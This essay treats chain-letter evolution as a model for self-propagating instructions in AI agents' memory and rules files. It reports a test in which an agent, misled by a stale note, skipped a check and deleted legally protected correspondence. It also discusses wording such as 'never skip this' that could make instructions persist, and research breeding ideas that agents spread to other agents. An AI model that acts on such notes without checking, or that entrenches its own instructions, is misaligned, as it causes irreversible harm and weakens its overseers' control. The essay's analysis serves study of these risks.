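# Chain letters and memetics as a model of self-propagating instructions among AI agents

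## What is a self-propagating text, and why compare agents' instructions to one?

A self-propagating text spreads or stays in use because its wording leads readers to copy or keep it. The plainest example is a chain letter, which explicitly asks its recipient to copy and distribute it. Paper chain letters circulated in the billions during the twentieth century, and hundreds of dated copies survive, so researchers can trace how the wording changed and which versions spread widely. The comparison with artificial intelligence is recent. Many AI agents now write instructions that later agents read, copy and edit. As with chain letters, some of these instructions might last because their wording leads agents to copy or keep them, whether or not they are useful.

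On 8 June 1922, someone in Birmingham, Alabama, mailed a very short typed chain letter. *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998), a study that draws on more than 900 dated letters, reproduces the text. The letter begins with a list of thirty earlier transfers, each with a sender and a receiver. It then asks the recipient to copy it out and mail it within twenty-four hours to nine people who deserve some luck. According to the letter, an unnamed American officer started the chain, which should circle the globe three times. It warns "DO NOT BREAK THE CHAIN" and promises bad luck to anyone who does, and a large piece of good luck after nine days to anyone who complies.

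Apart from the promise of luck and the threat, the letter gives readers almost nothing, since they don't learn anything, earn anything or get help from it. VanArsdale writes that chain letters in general do their readers no real service, except to deal with hopes and fears that the letters themselves created. That is perhaps slightly too strong. Wishing nine friends well is a small pleasure, and some people seem to have passed letters on to show off an important name in the list of senders, though they could have done either without this letter.

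A chain letter is a replicator, meaning something that people or machines copy more or less often depending on its own features. A tax form is not a replicator, even though millions of copies exist, because the tax office would print the same number whatever the form said. A text's fitness is the expected number of copies it leaves after one round of copying, counting the original if it survives. Fitness does not measure merit, so a false and useless letter can have a much higher fitness than a true and helpful one.

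Differences in fitness can change a population of texts. In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive or reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. While all three hold, the population evolves. The argument does not depend on a particular mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin expressly allowed for a cultural one. Resources do not have to be scarce either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster.

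Two versions of the Birmingham letter illustrate the conditions. In 1925 the newspaper columnist Helen Worth published a longer version, which kept the nine copies and the twenty-four hours but added a sentence marvelling at how often the prediction had come true. The letters therefore varied. Their differences were also inherited, because a person who obeyed the longer letter would normally copy the extra sentence too. Some invented numbers can illustrate the difference in copying. Suppose each version reaches ninety people, and everyone throws the original away. If ten recipients of the short letter send nine copies each, they produce ninety new letters, a fitness of 1. If twelve recipients of the long letter do the same, they produce 108, a fitness of 1.2. After ten rounds at these rates there are still ninety short letters, but about 557 long ones, or 86 per cent of the total.

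This would not happen if any one of the conditions were missing. If all the letters were identical, there would be nothing to select. If recipients decided by tossing a coin, the shares might change by chance, but the extra sentence would give no advantage. If everyone retold the letter from memory in new words, the sentence would get lost before its advantage could add up. Among the real letters, VanArsdale finds that the short version led the circulation in 1922 and 1923, and expanded versions led in 1925 and 1926. That fits the idea that the additions helped, but nobody can be sure, because the collection has only 34 letters of this type.

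### Agents that write their own instructions

An AI agent is a program built around a language model, a system trained to produce text. The program gives the model a task and a set of tools, such as tools for opening files or running commands. The model writes either a message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of how its coding agent works, describes this cycle as repeating until the model writes a final message and control returns to the user.

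A model's context window, the text in front of it, normally starts with nothing from earlier sessions, so anything an agent should know every time has to be in a file. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on managing agents' memory, describes the usual arrangement, in which ordinary text files with names such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md sit in the project folder. These files contain style rules, working habits and safety limits, and they enter the context in full before the agent does anything. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), nine of the agents studied ran on a default template that tells the agent it wakes up fresh each session. The agent must first read one file about who it is and another about whom it is helping, then the notes for today and yesterday.

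People used to write nearly all of this, but agents now write a good deal of it themselves. Anthropic documents two kinds of memory for Claude Code, its coding agent: instruction files that users write, and notes that the model writes for itself from the corrections and preferences it encounters. OpenAI's *Memories*, the equivalent page for Codex, describes a background process that turns past sessions into memory files for later ones. Agents can also write much more than short notes. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports on agents that start with no memory and practise on a series of projects. One of them finished ten projects with twelve files totalling about 110 kilobytes. In a later phase, it expanded the same twelve files to about 317 kilobytes by adding to its editing manuals, checking procedures and records of failure.

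An instruction pool is a stored set of prompts, rules, notes or skills that agents write, read, copy and edit over time. What stays in the pool can greatly affect what agents do later. In one test from *The Memory Trap* (2026), an agent had to apply rules for clearing out old stored data, and could first check them against the real inventory. Without any notes, it ran the check in all ten trials, found that the rules would destroy eleven years of correspondence that a legal order required to be preserved, and stopped. With a note left over from an earlier, harmless job of deleting a scheduled task, it skipped the check and deleted the correspondence in all ten trials.

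### The life of one note

Here is an invented example of how such a note spreads, using only features that Anthropic documents for Claude Code. A developer asks the agent to test an online shop. The agent runs all the tests at once, and two of them write to the same database and scramble the test data. The developer tells the agent to run them one at a time. The agent saves a note: "Run the database tests one by one, because running them together destroyed the test data. Never skip this."

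The next morning a new session begins with an empty context. The program loads the start of the memory index, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The agent finds a line there about the tests, opens the full note and runs the tests one at a time. A week later the developer asks it to add the rule to the project's CLAUDE.md so that colleagues get it too. The agent shortens the rule to "database tests one by one, never skip this" and leaves out the reason, which now appears only in the original note.

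Then somebody gives each test its own database, and the rule now slows every test run without preventing anything. The rule won't expire on its own. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period, but it keeps memory files until the user or the model edits or deletes them. A review might remove the rule. When the index nears its size limit, the program reminds the model to merge or drop stale entries. The developer can also ask the model to audit the instruction files, list outdated or conflicting rules, and propose edits for approval.

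The curator of the pool is whoever or whatever decides which entries stay. In the first kind of review, the curator is a model, and in the second it is a model and a person together. The curator comes to a line that no longer mentions the shared database but still ends with "never skip this". The agent wrote those words to influence the running of tests, but a cautious curator may take them as a reason to leave the line alone. If so, they have become a retention clause, which is wording that makes an instruction less likely to be deleted. The story does not show whether curators really respond this way, which would have to be measured.

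The story contains the ingredients of selection. In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) call an agent's memory heritable when it is durable enough to load again, influential enough to shape behaviour, and portable enough to reach future agents or sessions. They argue that any policy for deciding what stays, even keeping everything, acts as a selection regime. But Lewontin's conditions for evolution require parents and offspring, so an entry that merely survives, like an inscription on a rock, has not evolved. The comparison with chain letters is therefore weak unless the memory pool copies, merges or rewrites its entries.

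Only text moved in the example. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how it responds, did not change. Cuadros and colleagues also stress that an update to memory can change what a system does without changing its weights. An AI system that copied its own weights to another computer, or started more copies of itself, would need access to large files and to machines that could run them, whereas an instruction needs only a reader. It can even pass between models from different companies, since Anthropic lets Claude Code read the AGENTS.md files that people set up for other coding agents.

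### Why an instruction lasts

An instruction that is still in the pool after a year may have lasted because it helped with the task. For example, a rule that gives the right command for building the software helps each time an agent uses it, and the work gets worse if someone deletes it.

Or its author may have wanted to protect it. A security team, for example, might add a line above its rules asking that nobody delete them without the team's approval. Protection can also work without any such wording. Organisations that use Claude Code can install a central instruction file that individual developers can't exclude through their settings.

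The remaining possibility is that, as with a chain letter, the wording itself makes readers keep the instruction, regardless of its effect on the task or its author's intent. The line about the database tests would be an example if a curator kept it because of its last three words.

An instruction can last for all of these reasons at once. A rule against publishing passwords might be useful, have an author who wanted it kept, and sound too alarming to delete. Survival alone is therefore weak evidence of why an instruction lasted, and inertia makes it weaker still. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions through the edit histories of 1,867 software repositories. The typical file more than tripled its number of instructions over its life. Two thirds of deleted instructions disappeared in wholesale rewrites, where nobody judged them one by one.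 The longer an instruction had been in place, the less likely anyone was to delete it.

Chakrabarti attributes this to forgetting. Adding a rule is easy, but removing it safely becomes very hard once nobody remembers why it is there. Two rules may cover the same need, so that each looks unnecessary when removed alone and problems appear only when both are gone. A thorough check would have to try the possible combinations, and the median file, with 39 instructions, has about 550 billion of them. Only 0.9 per cent of the instructions included the reason for them.

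This finding makes dull, harmless or obsolete rules the baseline. Most of them will last a long time even without wording that tells curators to keep them, so a test of a retention clause has to show that instructions with the clause outlast similar ones without it. But the finding also suggests that wording could matter, because a curator who cannot tell what a rule is for has little else to judge it by, and "never skip this" implies that the rule has a reason behind it.

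People can deliberately word an instruction so that it stays in a pool and spreads. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, bred ideas that agents wrote into their memory files and urged on other agents. They also distinguish copying that the system performs automatically from copying by an agent persuaded by an idea, which helps show where wording might have the same effect without anyone intending it. A program that reloads a file every morning reloads all of it, regardless of the wording. Wording can make a difference only when an agent chooses what to keep or pass on, whether by summarising its notes, promoting a rule to a shared file, or deciding what to cut.

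"Without anyone intending it" refers to a change's effect on how well a text spreads, since the change itself may be deliberate. Most of the successful changes to chain letters began as deliberate edits, according to VanArsdale, but the people who made them often did not foresee why they would work. Likewise, an agent might write "never skip this" only because it wants the tests to run properly. The open question is whether such phrases become more common in a pool because curators leave them in.

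## How do we know that chain letters evolved?

The evidence that chain letters evolved comes from letters that people happened to keep. To meet Lewontin's conditions, it has to show that the letters varied, that copies resembled the letters they came from, and that some versions left more copies than others.

Anyone who reads a few chain letters can see that they vary. Inheritance shows up in odd details that last for decades. A letter from 1944 in VanArsdale's archive contains the sentence "It has been around the world four times", and an Australian letter from 1997 has the same sentence with "nine" instead of "four". The Australian letter and one mailed from Bloomsbury, New Jersey, in 1959 both include a story about money won and a life lost in the Philippines. Two people are unlikely to have invented this story independently. But a shared story shows only that two letters are related.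 To find out which came from which, researchers have to reconstruct a lineage, meaning a text together with its ancestors and descendants.

Until the 1970s, people mostly copied chain letters by hand or typewriter. Almost every letter since 1980 is a photocopy, which repeats the text exactly, but VanArsdale estimates that after about fifteen rounds of photocopying the words become wavy and spotted. Then somebody has to retype the letter and guess at the faded parts. So a photocopied letter would stay the same for a while and then pick up several changes at once.

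### Thirty-three versions of one letter

Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, built a family tree for 33 letters that Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had collected between 1980 and 1995. The letters average about 2,000 characters, and all are versions of the same text. It contains a request for twenty copies within 96 hours and stories meant to persuade readers to comply. In the older versions, an air force officer receives $70,000, a General Welch dies in the Philippines after failing to pass the letter on, and an office employee called Carlo Daddit forgets it and loses his job. VanArsdale calls the type Death-Lottery because it combines a letter about a death with one about a lottery win.

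The 33 letters have 15 different titles between them, 23 names for the office employee and 25 for the supposed author. Sentences have moved or disappeared. Bennett received a second, identical copy of only three of the letters. The collection began as a hobby, and most of the letters are undated. The researchers typed each letter into a computer in lower case, leaving out line breaks, marginal notes and any dates, so that it became one long string of characters.

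They first tried multiple alignment, a common way of comparing genes. A program lines up as many matching passages as it can and treats letters with more matches as closer relatives. But it finds matches only where the passages come in the same order, and somebody had moved sentences around in letters L12 and L26. Leaving those two out did not solve the problem, because the program then grouped L6, L7 and L13 together, apparently just for being short. A short letter has less text in which to differ, so a simple count of differences makes short letters look more alike than they are.

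Bennett and colleagues turned to file compression instead. A program such as zip shrinks a file by finding repeated material and storing it more briefly. If someone compresses two letters together, any passage that occurs in both counts as a repeat, wherever it stands, and the joint file comes out smaller than the two separate files added up. The saving measures how much the letters share. Long letters would save more simply by being long, so the researchers divided the saving by the size of the joint file. VanArsdale writes the measure out like this:

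r(A,B) = [i(A) + i(B) − i(AB)] / i(AB)

Here i(A) and i(B) are the compressed sizes of letters A and B, and i(AB) is the compressed size of both together. Suppose A compresses to 900 units, B to 1,000, and both together to 1,200. Compressing them together saves 700 units, so their relatedness is 700/1,200, or 0.58. Relatedness ranges from 0 for letters with nothing in common to 1 for identical letters, since the second copy adds nothing to the joint file.

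The result depends on the compression program. An ideal program would shrink every file to the smallest possible size, but no program can do that in a practical amount of time, so the researchers used GenCompress, which Xin Chen had written for genomes. *Clustering by Compression* (Cilibrasi and Vitányi, 2005) later presented a general measure of this kind, the normalized compression distance, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

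The 33 letters form 528 pairs. Once the researchers had a score for each pair, standard software could turn the scores into a tree. The main decision left to them was where to put the root, the presumed common ancestor. They put it near L15, which had one of the earliest dates.

### What changed and what stayed

The letters nearest the root have religious titles, come from "the Netherlands" and include the sentence "For no reason should it be broken." Further along, the title becomes "With love all things are possible", the Netherlands becomes New England, General Welch becomes Gene Welch, and the sentence about not breaking the chain disappears. On a later branch, St Jude appears and the officer's $70,000 grows to $470,000. Most letters on that branch also add a story about a woman in California with expensive car repairs.

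Names changed the most. Carlo Daddit also appears as Craduit, Babbit, Brent and Depot. Bennett and colleagues explain that an unfamiliar name has little meaning to help a typist catch a mistake. But readers sometimes noticed the changes. Bennett, Li and Ma's *Chain Letters Home Page* (1999) includes a message from Sonia John, who had kept a version taped to her wall for ten years or more. A friend who read it protested that the letter must be a fake because it said "Gene Wall" instead of "General Walsh".

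Bennett and colleagues report that the mishaps that befall people who break the chain changed less than the names, and that the parts a letter needs to spread did not change at all. They compare those parts to the active site of an enzyme, which hardly mutates because the enzyme stops working if it does. That is slightly too strong for this type of letter in general, since VanArsdale has one from 1987 that asks for ten copies instead of the usual twenty. The instructions may have been stable because typists understood them and so copied them more carefully. Or typists may have garbled them now and then, but the garbled letters were copied so rarely that none reached a collector. We can't tell which from the 33 letters.

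One change in wording made a second one necessary. In nearly all the older letters that mention a death, the general "lost his life", and something happened "before his death". In the later ones, Gene Welch "lost his wife", and it happened "before her death". Whoever first typed "wife" for "life", by accident or on purpose, left a passage that didn't make sense until "his death" became "her death". Biologists know of similar pairs of mutations, in which either one alone is harmful but both together are not.

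Letters with "wife" do not necessarily all come from the same retyping, however. L29, which is close to the older group, already has it. VanArsdale also found "wife" in a letter from 1975, and thinks the change probably occurred many more times without spreading. Anyone can make a one-letter slip, so to trace descent he prefers what he calls features, changes so particular that two people would be unlikely to make them independently.

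### Is the tree right?

David Morrison raises the biologist's objection in *Phylogenetics of chain letters?* (2019), on the blog Phylogenetic Networks: similar letters are not necessarily closely related. Suppose two letters both have "New England" where older ones had "the Netherlands". That is evidence that they belong together, because somebody probably made the change once and later copyists inherited it. Two letters that both still have "the Netherlands" may come from quite different branches. Biologists therefore rely on shared changes from the ancestral state. A compression program counts both matches in the same way, because it has no information about which state came first.

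Morrison also ran the similarity scores through NeighborNet, which draws a web where similarities conflict, whereas a tree would hide the conflict. The letters did not look particularly tree-like. Much of their content appeared in only one letter, and the shared content formed a web. He found several reasonably clear groups but did not know where to place L2, L13, L23 and L31. He concluded that nobody knows whether the published tree is the real history.

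He is right in principle. How much his point matters depends on whether the tree agrees with evidence that was not used to build it. The letters' dates were not used, and the two oldest dated letters, L4 and L15, both fall near the root. But the researchers had put L15 there themselves, so only L4 counts as a test. The wording is better evidence. "St. Jude" and "$470,000" occur on one branch and nowhere else. The program's input included those words, but they are only a few characters in about 2,000, so they can hardly have decided the grouping. VanArsdale checked the small branches and was impressed. For example, the tree places L16, L24 and L27 next to each other, and all three contain "George Welch".

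The order of the larger branches is less certain, and VanArsdale found a probable mistake in it. His archive has 181 letters of this type. He explains in *The Paper Chain Letter Archive* that he dates them by postmark where he can and checks the transcriptions keystroke by keystroke, including errors. The archive includes thirteen of Bennett's dated letters, so the two samples overlap, but it is much larger and most of its letters are dated.

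The mistake is that Bennett's tree shows the title "Kiss someone you love when you get this letter and make magic" descending from "With love all things are possible". VanArsdale has three untitled letters from February, April and May 1983. His earliest Love letter dates from June of that year and his earliest Kiss letter from October, and below the title both are nearly identical to the untitled ones. Most likely, an older title was lost from the top of a photocopy, and people added the Love and Kiss titles separately to the untitled letter.

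The rest of the text fits this. Letters with an older title used the word "prayer" for the letter itself. When someone put a Bible verse at the top, "prayer" became "quote". With the verse gone, "quote" made no sense, and copyists changed it to "paper" or "letter". VanArsdale admits that "paper" could also be a misreading of "prayer" on some letter that nobody collected. But his comparison of wordings also shows that the untitled and Kiss letters promise good luck "provided you in turn send it back out", as the older letters do, while the Love letters have "providing you, in turn, send it on", so if the Kiss letters came from the Love letters, somebody must have put the old phrase back.

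Bennett's sample had no untitled letters, which explains part of the error. The measure would have been wrong even with untitled letters, because it treats a long new title as a bigger difference than a short one. VanArsdale gives the Love title as 35 characters and the Kiss title as 61. Suppose, for simplicity, that the untitled letter compresses to 900 units and each character of a new title adds one. Compared with the untitled letter, the Love letter scores 900/935, or 0.96, and the Kiss letter scores 900/961, or 0.94. The Love letter therefore appears closer to the untitled ancestor, though each letter is one change away from it. VanArsdale suggests comparing these letters without their titles.

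Bennett and colleagues also used the sum that Gene Welch receives to argue that the Love letters came before the Kiss letters. The sum is $775,000 in the older letters, $7,755,000 in the Love letters and $7,755 in nearly all the Kiss letters. If Kiss came before Love, the sum would have had to shrink a hundredfold and then grow a thousandfold. But typists often drop or add digits, and VanArsdale warns against using sums of money to trace descent for that reason.

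### Letters with two parents

A family tree of this kind gives each letter one parent. This is usually correct, since people normally copy the letter they have just received. But a copyist sometimes adds a passage from another letter. VanArsdale calls this a transfer.

L28 is Bennett's example. Most of its text places it in the St Jude branch, but its officer gets $70,000, not $470,000, and its victim is "Gen. Welch", as in the oldest letters. It also has the car-repair story. In all of Bennett's other letters with that story, Welch loses his wife 51 days after receiving the letter, but in L28 he loses her after six. The researchers thought it unbelievable that separate accidents had produced this combination. They concluded that somebody had two letters at hand while composing L28, or possibly L21, another letter that fits the branch badly.

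They may be right, but the case is weaker than it looks. A typist who couldn't read the first digit of a faded "$470,000" would type "$70,000", and dropping one letter turns "Gene" into "Gen." L28 could have inherited "six days" from an early letter with the car story, since VanArsdale's earliest example, from July 1988, also has "six days". He thinks "51" began as a misreading of "six" on a bad photocopy. Only two small slips would then have to coincide, which is unlikely but possible.

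Better evidence comes from the Kiss and Love titles. For about ten years a letter had one or the other. Then letters with both began to appear. No typist produces a whole title by accident, so the second title must have been copied from another letter. VanArsdale compared 25 letters with both titles and traced them to at least five separate transfers. In some, Kiss is directly above Love. In others, Kiss is at the top and Love at the bottom, and the text between them looks pieced together from two letters. Of the 28 Death-Lottery letters in the archive from 1996 and 1997, 15 descend from one of these combinations. The Death-Lottery type itself began when someone put two letters on one page.

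Transfers are a problem for any method based on overall similarity, because borrowed text makes a letter seem more closely related to the branch it borrowed from. Bennett and colleagues mention a similar problem with languages. Dario Benedetto, Emanuele Caglioti and Vittorio Loreto used a closely related method to build a tree from 52 translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The tree was surprisingly good, except that it placed English among the Romance languages, next to French, from which English has borrowed many words. Mixed letters may also partly explain why Morrison got a net.

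None of this changes the finding that the letters inherited their text, since a letter with two parents inherits from both. But even a perfect family tree would not show that one version spread better than another, so we also need dates and counts. Of the ten Death-Lottery letters that VanArsdale counts under these titles for 1978 to 1980, nine have a corrupted verse from Proverbs at the top and one has a verse from Matthew. All 24 that he counts for 1984 to 1986 have Kiss or Love there instead. In a population of millions, chance alone should take far longer than that to replace one version with another, unless a small circle of senders was producing most of the copies. VanArsdale does suspect that a core of habitual senders kept many letters going.

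### Petitions with a record of their route

Researchers have to guess from the text which paper letter was copied from which, but some e-mail petitions included a record of this. Each signer added a name to the bottom of the list and forwarded the message to friends, so every copy contained the whole chain of signers back to the start. *Tracing information flow on a global scale using Internet chain-letter data* (Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg, 2008) used these lists to reconstruct how a 2002–2003 petition against the coming war in Iraq had spread. The reconstruction was based on 637 copies with different lists, found in public mailing-list archives, which together had nearly 20,000 signers.

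In principle, if two lists begin with the same 200 names and then differ, the petition forked after the 200th signer. In practice, people had tampered with the lists in much the same ways as with chain letters. Some had replaced names with those of politicians. Some copies were missing blocks of up to five names, and others repeated blocks of up to twenty. One copy mixed the endings of two different lists, so even here a copy could have two parents.

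The researchers drew a link from each name to the name directly below it, which gave 19,302 names and 19,784 links. A tree with that many names can have only 19,301 links, so they had to remove 483. They chose the tree whose links occurred in the most copies, then removed names that no longer led to a copy they had found, which left 18,119 signers.

The tree was extremely long and thin. The median signer was 288 steps from the start, and 94 per cent of signers had exactly one person below them. They had expected a bushy tree, because the few messages with intact address lists had gone to many people at once. The tree from 316 copies of a petition for American public broadcasting, which began circulating in 1995, had a similar shape.

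An ordinary epidemic model does not produce this. The researchers simulated one on the friendship links of 4.4 million users of LiveJournal, an online community. Each recipient had a 65 per cent chance of discarding the message and otherwise sent it to all their friends. The visible part of the simulated tree had a median depth of only 5, and 19 per cent of its signers had exactly one person below them.

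So Liben-Nowell and Kleinberg changed the model to have people wait for different lengths of time before responding, and then sign the copy with the longest list. People also often replied to everyone who had received the same message instead of sending it to new people. A group of friends would then sign a single list one after another, rather than start several short ones as before. When about 95 per cent of replies went back to the group, the simulated trees came close to the real one in depth, width and the share of signers with one person below them. Only a tiny fraction of the simulations produced trees that large, and the researchers discarded the rest because they wanted to study messages that had spread widely.

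### The petitions that nobody found

Golub and Jackson (2010) argued that discarding small trees, together with the scarcity of posted copies, could explain the strange shape without any waiting or group replies. In their model, each signer sends the petition to 30 new people, and each of them signs independently with a probability of just under 1 in 30, so a signer brings in slightly less than one new signer on average. About 36 in 100 petitions end with their first signer because none of the 30 recipients signs, and more than half have ended one step later. Very rarely, a petition continues for hundreds of steps by luck.

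They then simulated what a researcher would find. They picked a few signers at random, about as many as had posted copies of the public broadcasting petition in the part of the tree they were studying, and kept only the signers on the paths leading back from them. They discarded results that were not about as large as the real tree and collected 10,000 that were. These simulated trees matched the real one fairly closely in depth and width, and the distribution of visible recruits per signer was almost the same. They add, in a passage quoted in Good Authority's *Selection bias in the study of chain emails* (2010), that most simulated petitions stay very small and "have virtually no chance of being observed".

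Golub and Jackson picked their settings partly by trial and error, and claim only that such a process can match the data, so people may still have replied to the group. But the work shows how misleading the visible tree can be. In the simulations, some signers recruited as many as eight others. Most of those branches contained no posted copy, so they were missing from the reconstruction, and the signer appeared to have recruited one person.

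Kleinberg, Chierichetti and Liben-Nowell (2011), in *Reconstructing Patterns of Information Diffusion from Incomplete Observations*, then proved that this pattern depends little on the particular model. As long as there is some limit on how many people each signer can recruit, nearly everyone in the visible tree will have exactly one visible recruit if posting is rare enough. We can see why in the Iraq petition, whose visible tree has 557 end points, each a person who posted a copy. A tree always has fewer forks than end points, so there can be at most 556 forks. That leaves at least 17,006 of the 18,119 signers, or 93.9 per cent, with exactly one person directly below them. The actual figure was 94.3 per cent, so arithmetic explains almost all of this pattern. It does not explain the great length of the lists. Chance, in the case of a rare large petition, and the habit of replying to the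 group both remain possible explanations for that.

The same three researchers estimated how many signers were missing from the tree. Apart from the 557 people at the end points, the tree contains 17,562 signers, who are visible because someone further down posted a copy. They would have been found whether or not they posted a copy themselves, so they are a fair sample of how often signers posted. Only 63 of them did, or 0.36 per cent. With the 557 at the end points, that makes 620 people who posted. If they were 0.36 per cent of all signers, there were about 173,000 signers in total, and the tree contains about a tenth of them. The researchers put the number of e-mailed copies at roughly 3.5 million, though they warn that the data were at the limit of what their method can handle. The low rate of posting also counts against the earlier model with group replies, which fitted best when about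 22 per cent of signers posted.

The same problem is worse for paper chain letters, because they usually leave no list from which to estimate how many are missing. Researchers see only the lineages that survived long enough, and in large enough numbers, for somebody to keep a copy. VanArsdale estimates that people distributed well over a billion letters of the Death-Lottery type, and he has 181. He thinks there were probably thousands of major changes to chain letters every year, most of which never spread enough to reach his collection. Bennett and colleagues are also certain that many letters died out because too many recipients broke the chain.

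This limits what we can conclude from the wording. If every surviving letter threatens its reader with a death, the threat may have helped them spread, but the thousands of letters that failed may have threatened death too. A phrase that becomes more common from year to year while rival versions decline gives better evidence that it helped than one that merely appears in every survivor. Agents' instruction files can be easier to study because edit histories like the ones Chakrabarti used also preserve deleted entries.

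## Which wordings made people keep and copy a letter?

The Paper Chain Letter Archive's *Think a Prayer* (1959) gives the full text of a chain letter mailed from Bloomsbury, New Jersey, in October 1959. After a verse from Proverbs, the letter promises good luck within four days and assures the recipient that this is no joke. It tells the recipient to send twenty copies to friends who need luck, to send no money, and to pass the letter on within 96 hours rather than keep it. According to the letter, an American officer received $7,000, and Don Elliott received $60,000 but lost it because he broke the chain. It also says that General Walsh, who had won $665,000, failed to circulate the prayer and died in the Philippines six days after getting it. A list of 26 names follows.

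Snopes, a fact-checking website, describes a letter like this by its contents: an invocation, an account of the letter's origin, a success story, a punishment story, and an instruction with a promise. VanArsdale sorts the wording by what it gets the recipient to do. The recipient has to keep the letter long enough to copy it, decide to comply, make complete and readable copies, and send them to people likely to do the same. VanArsdale calls the way a wording achieves this a "device".

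The dated letters in his archive show when a wording appeared, what it replaced and roughly how long it lasted, but rarely what a recipient was thinking. He mostly offers informed guesses about motives, based on the texts and on remarks by people who forwarded letters.

### Getting past the first glance

The main danger to a chain letter is that the recipient throws it away at once. VanArsdale thinks people recognise a chain letter mostly by its title and first words. Recognition helps if the reader believes in that particular letter and hurts if the reader is tired of it, which may be why most successful new types started with a new title. He suggests that a letter does best when it looks traditional to some readers and new to others.

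His best example is the sentence "Do not send money." In the spring of 1935, a chain letter called Send-a-Dime spread across the United States. Recipients were supposed to mail ten cents to the person at the top of a list, and one restaurant owner in Denver received 2,363 copies in two days. The hopes of easy money soon collapsed, and the letters became a nuisance. Luck letters looked much the same, because whoever wrote Send-a-Dime had modelled it on one of them. By 1939, some luck letters included "Do not send money" and had the list of names moved to the bottom. Whether anybody enclosed a coin made little difference to circulation, but readers who saw those words knew immediately that this was not the discredited money letter.

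The dates fit this explanation fairly well. The sentence appeared in 1939, four years after the craze, and in 1952 a reporter wrote that nearly all luck letters had it. For the explanation to hold, money letters must still have been annoying people in 1939.

Other wordings discouraged readers from laughing. VanArsdale dates "this is no joke" to 1952, although his own index lists "Its not a joke" in a letter from March 1948. He doubts that the phrase served to set real letters apart from parodies, since the parodies of the time made fun of money letters. More likely it kept people from treating the threats as funny. A recipient who jokes about the letter can put off other people, while the letter loses only one reader if he disbelieves it silently. VanArsdale quotes a French letter of 1928 in which a man who did not take it seriously saw his home ruined nine days later. On an American postcard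 of 1941, a woman makes fun of the prayer and her daughter goes blind on the thirteenth day. In a letter of 1949, a detective in the Philippines laughs and dies in an accident.

### Stories for five kinds of reader

Testimonials are short stories about earlier recipients. They became established in luck letters around 1928, and in one Brazilian letter from 1994, seven of them fill more than half the text. VanArsdale divides them into five types by what happens to the person in the story.

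| Type | Example | Reader it is likely to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Win | General Patton received $1,600 after getting the letter (1952) | Someone who has had good luck since the letter came, even a former sceptic |
| Comply and win | Roosevelt won a third term as president 52 hours after mailing the letter (1949) | Someone hoping for a particular gain, such as a lottery prize |
| Lose | Mr Nevin broke the chain and lost everything he had (1939) | Someone who cannot risk bad luck now, for example with a son at war |
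| Win, then lose | Dr Anderson won $25,000 but lost it because he broke the chain (1944) | Someone who has had good luck but has not sent any copies |
| Lose, then win | Mr ASC forgot the letter and lost his job, then sent 30 copies and found a new one (1996) | Someone who missed the deadline and has had bad luck since |

A single gain or loss is easy to put down to chance. VanArsdale argues that a reversal is more persuasive, because the letter then seems to have caused two events in a row. The types of story also complement each other. Suppose a recipient leaves the letter on a desk for a few weeks. If something good happens, it matches the stories about winners, and the recipient may feel a debt or fear losing the gain. If something bad happens, it matches Mr ASC's lost job, and the recipient can still hope to undo it by copying the letter. Getting people to keep the letter at first therefore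 helps, because it allows time for an event that fits one of the stories.

Some stories also made copying easier. In a 1974 letter, Constantine Diso has his secretary make 24 copies and wins two million dollars in a lottery. VanArsdale suggests that the story showed managers how to comply without doing the copying themselves, and appealed to lottery players when American states were starting lotteries. Comparing states with and without a lottery could test the second idea, but his sample is too small and geographically uneven.

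The types imply different bargains. In the Win and Win-then-lose stories, the letter brings luck on arrival, and the recipient then owes it to others to pass the letter on. In the other stories, luck is the reward for making copies. Death-Lottery letters combine two letters, so they contain both bargains. People who tried to reconcile the two bargains could weaken the letter. In two English letters of 1992, the husband in the Philippines story receives his money after circulating the letter, but his wife dies anyway, so the story no longer gives readers a reason to obey.

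### Penalties that fit the offence

In the Death-Lottery letters, an office employee named Carlo Daddit forgets the letter and loses his job. He then finds the letter again, mails twenty copies and gets a better job. In the next story, Dalan Fairchild does not believe the letter, throws it away and dies nine days later.

The difference matches how each man affected the letter's chances of being copied. Someone who forgot a letter can still make twenty copies next month, but needs to be told that it is worth doing. A letter that has been thrown away can't be copied, so offering its reader a second chance would gain nothing. VanArsdale states the rule that, in these letters, lateness may bring misfortune but rarely death, while anything that makes further copying impossible brings death.

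The rule does not always hold. General Walsh dies even though he only failed to circulate his letter and did not destroy it. VanArsdale explains that the general had taken a large sum from the charm and given nothing back. That is a fair reading, but it preserves the rule only by making ingratitude another offence punishable by death. Other letters did not grade their penalties at all. In one from August 1941, in The Paper Chain Letter Archive (1941), "a great misfortune" comes to the family of anyone who fails to send it, and also to the family of a woman who made fun of it. The dated text does contain the contrast between Daddit and Fairchild, and the contrast makes good sense. Whether it helped the letters spread is a guess, because nobody has a comparable set of letters in which the late man died and the unbeliever lost his job.

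### Death on the ninth day

Fairchild may never have existed, but VanArsdale estimated that about 36,000 people did die exactly nine days after throwing away a letter of this type. He assumed that a typical English-speaking adult received about ten such letters in 25 years and discarded six of them in disbelief. With 250 million such adults, that makes 1.5 billion discarded letters. The American death rate in 1999 was 877 per 100,000 people a year, so the chance of dying on any particular day was 0.00877/365, or about 0.000024. Multiplying that chance by 1.5 billion gives about 36,000 deaths.

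The number of letters per person is a rough guess, and the death rate is for the whole American population. But if people had discarded only a tenth as many letters, there would still have been 3,600 such deaths. Just as many people would have died on the fifth day or the twelfth, so a letter could have named either of those days instead.

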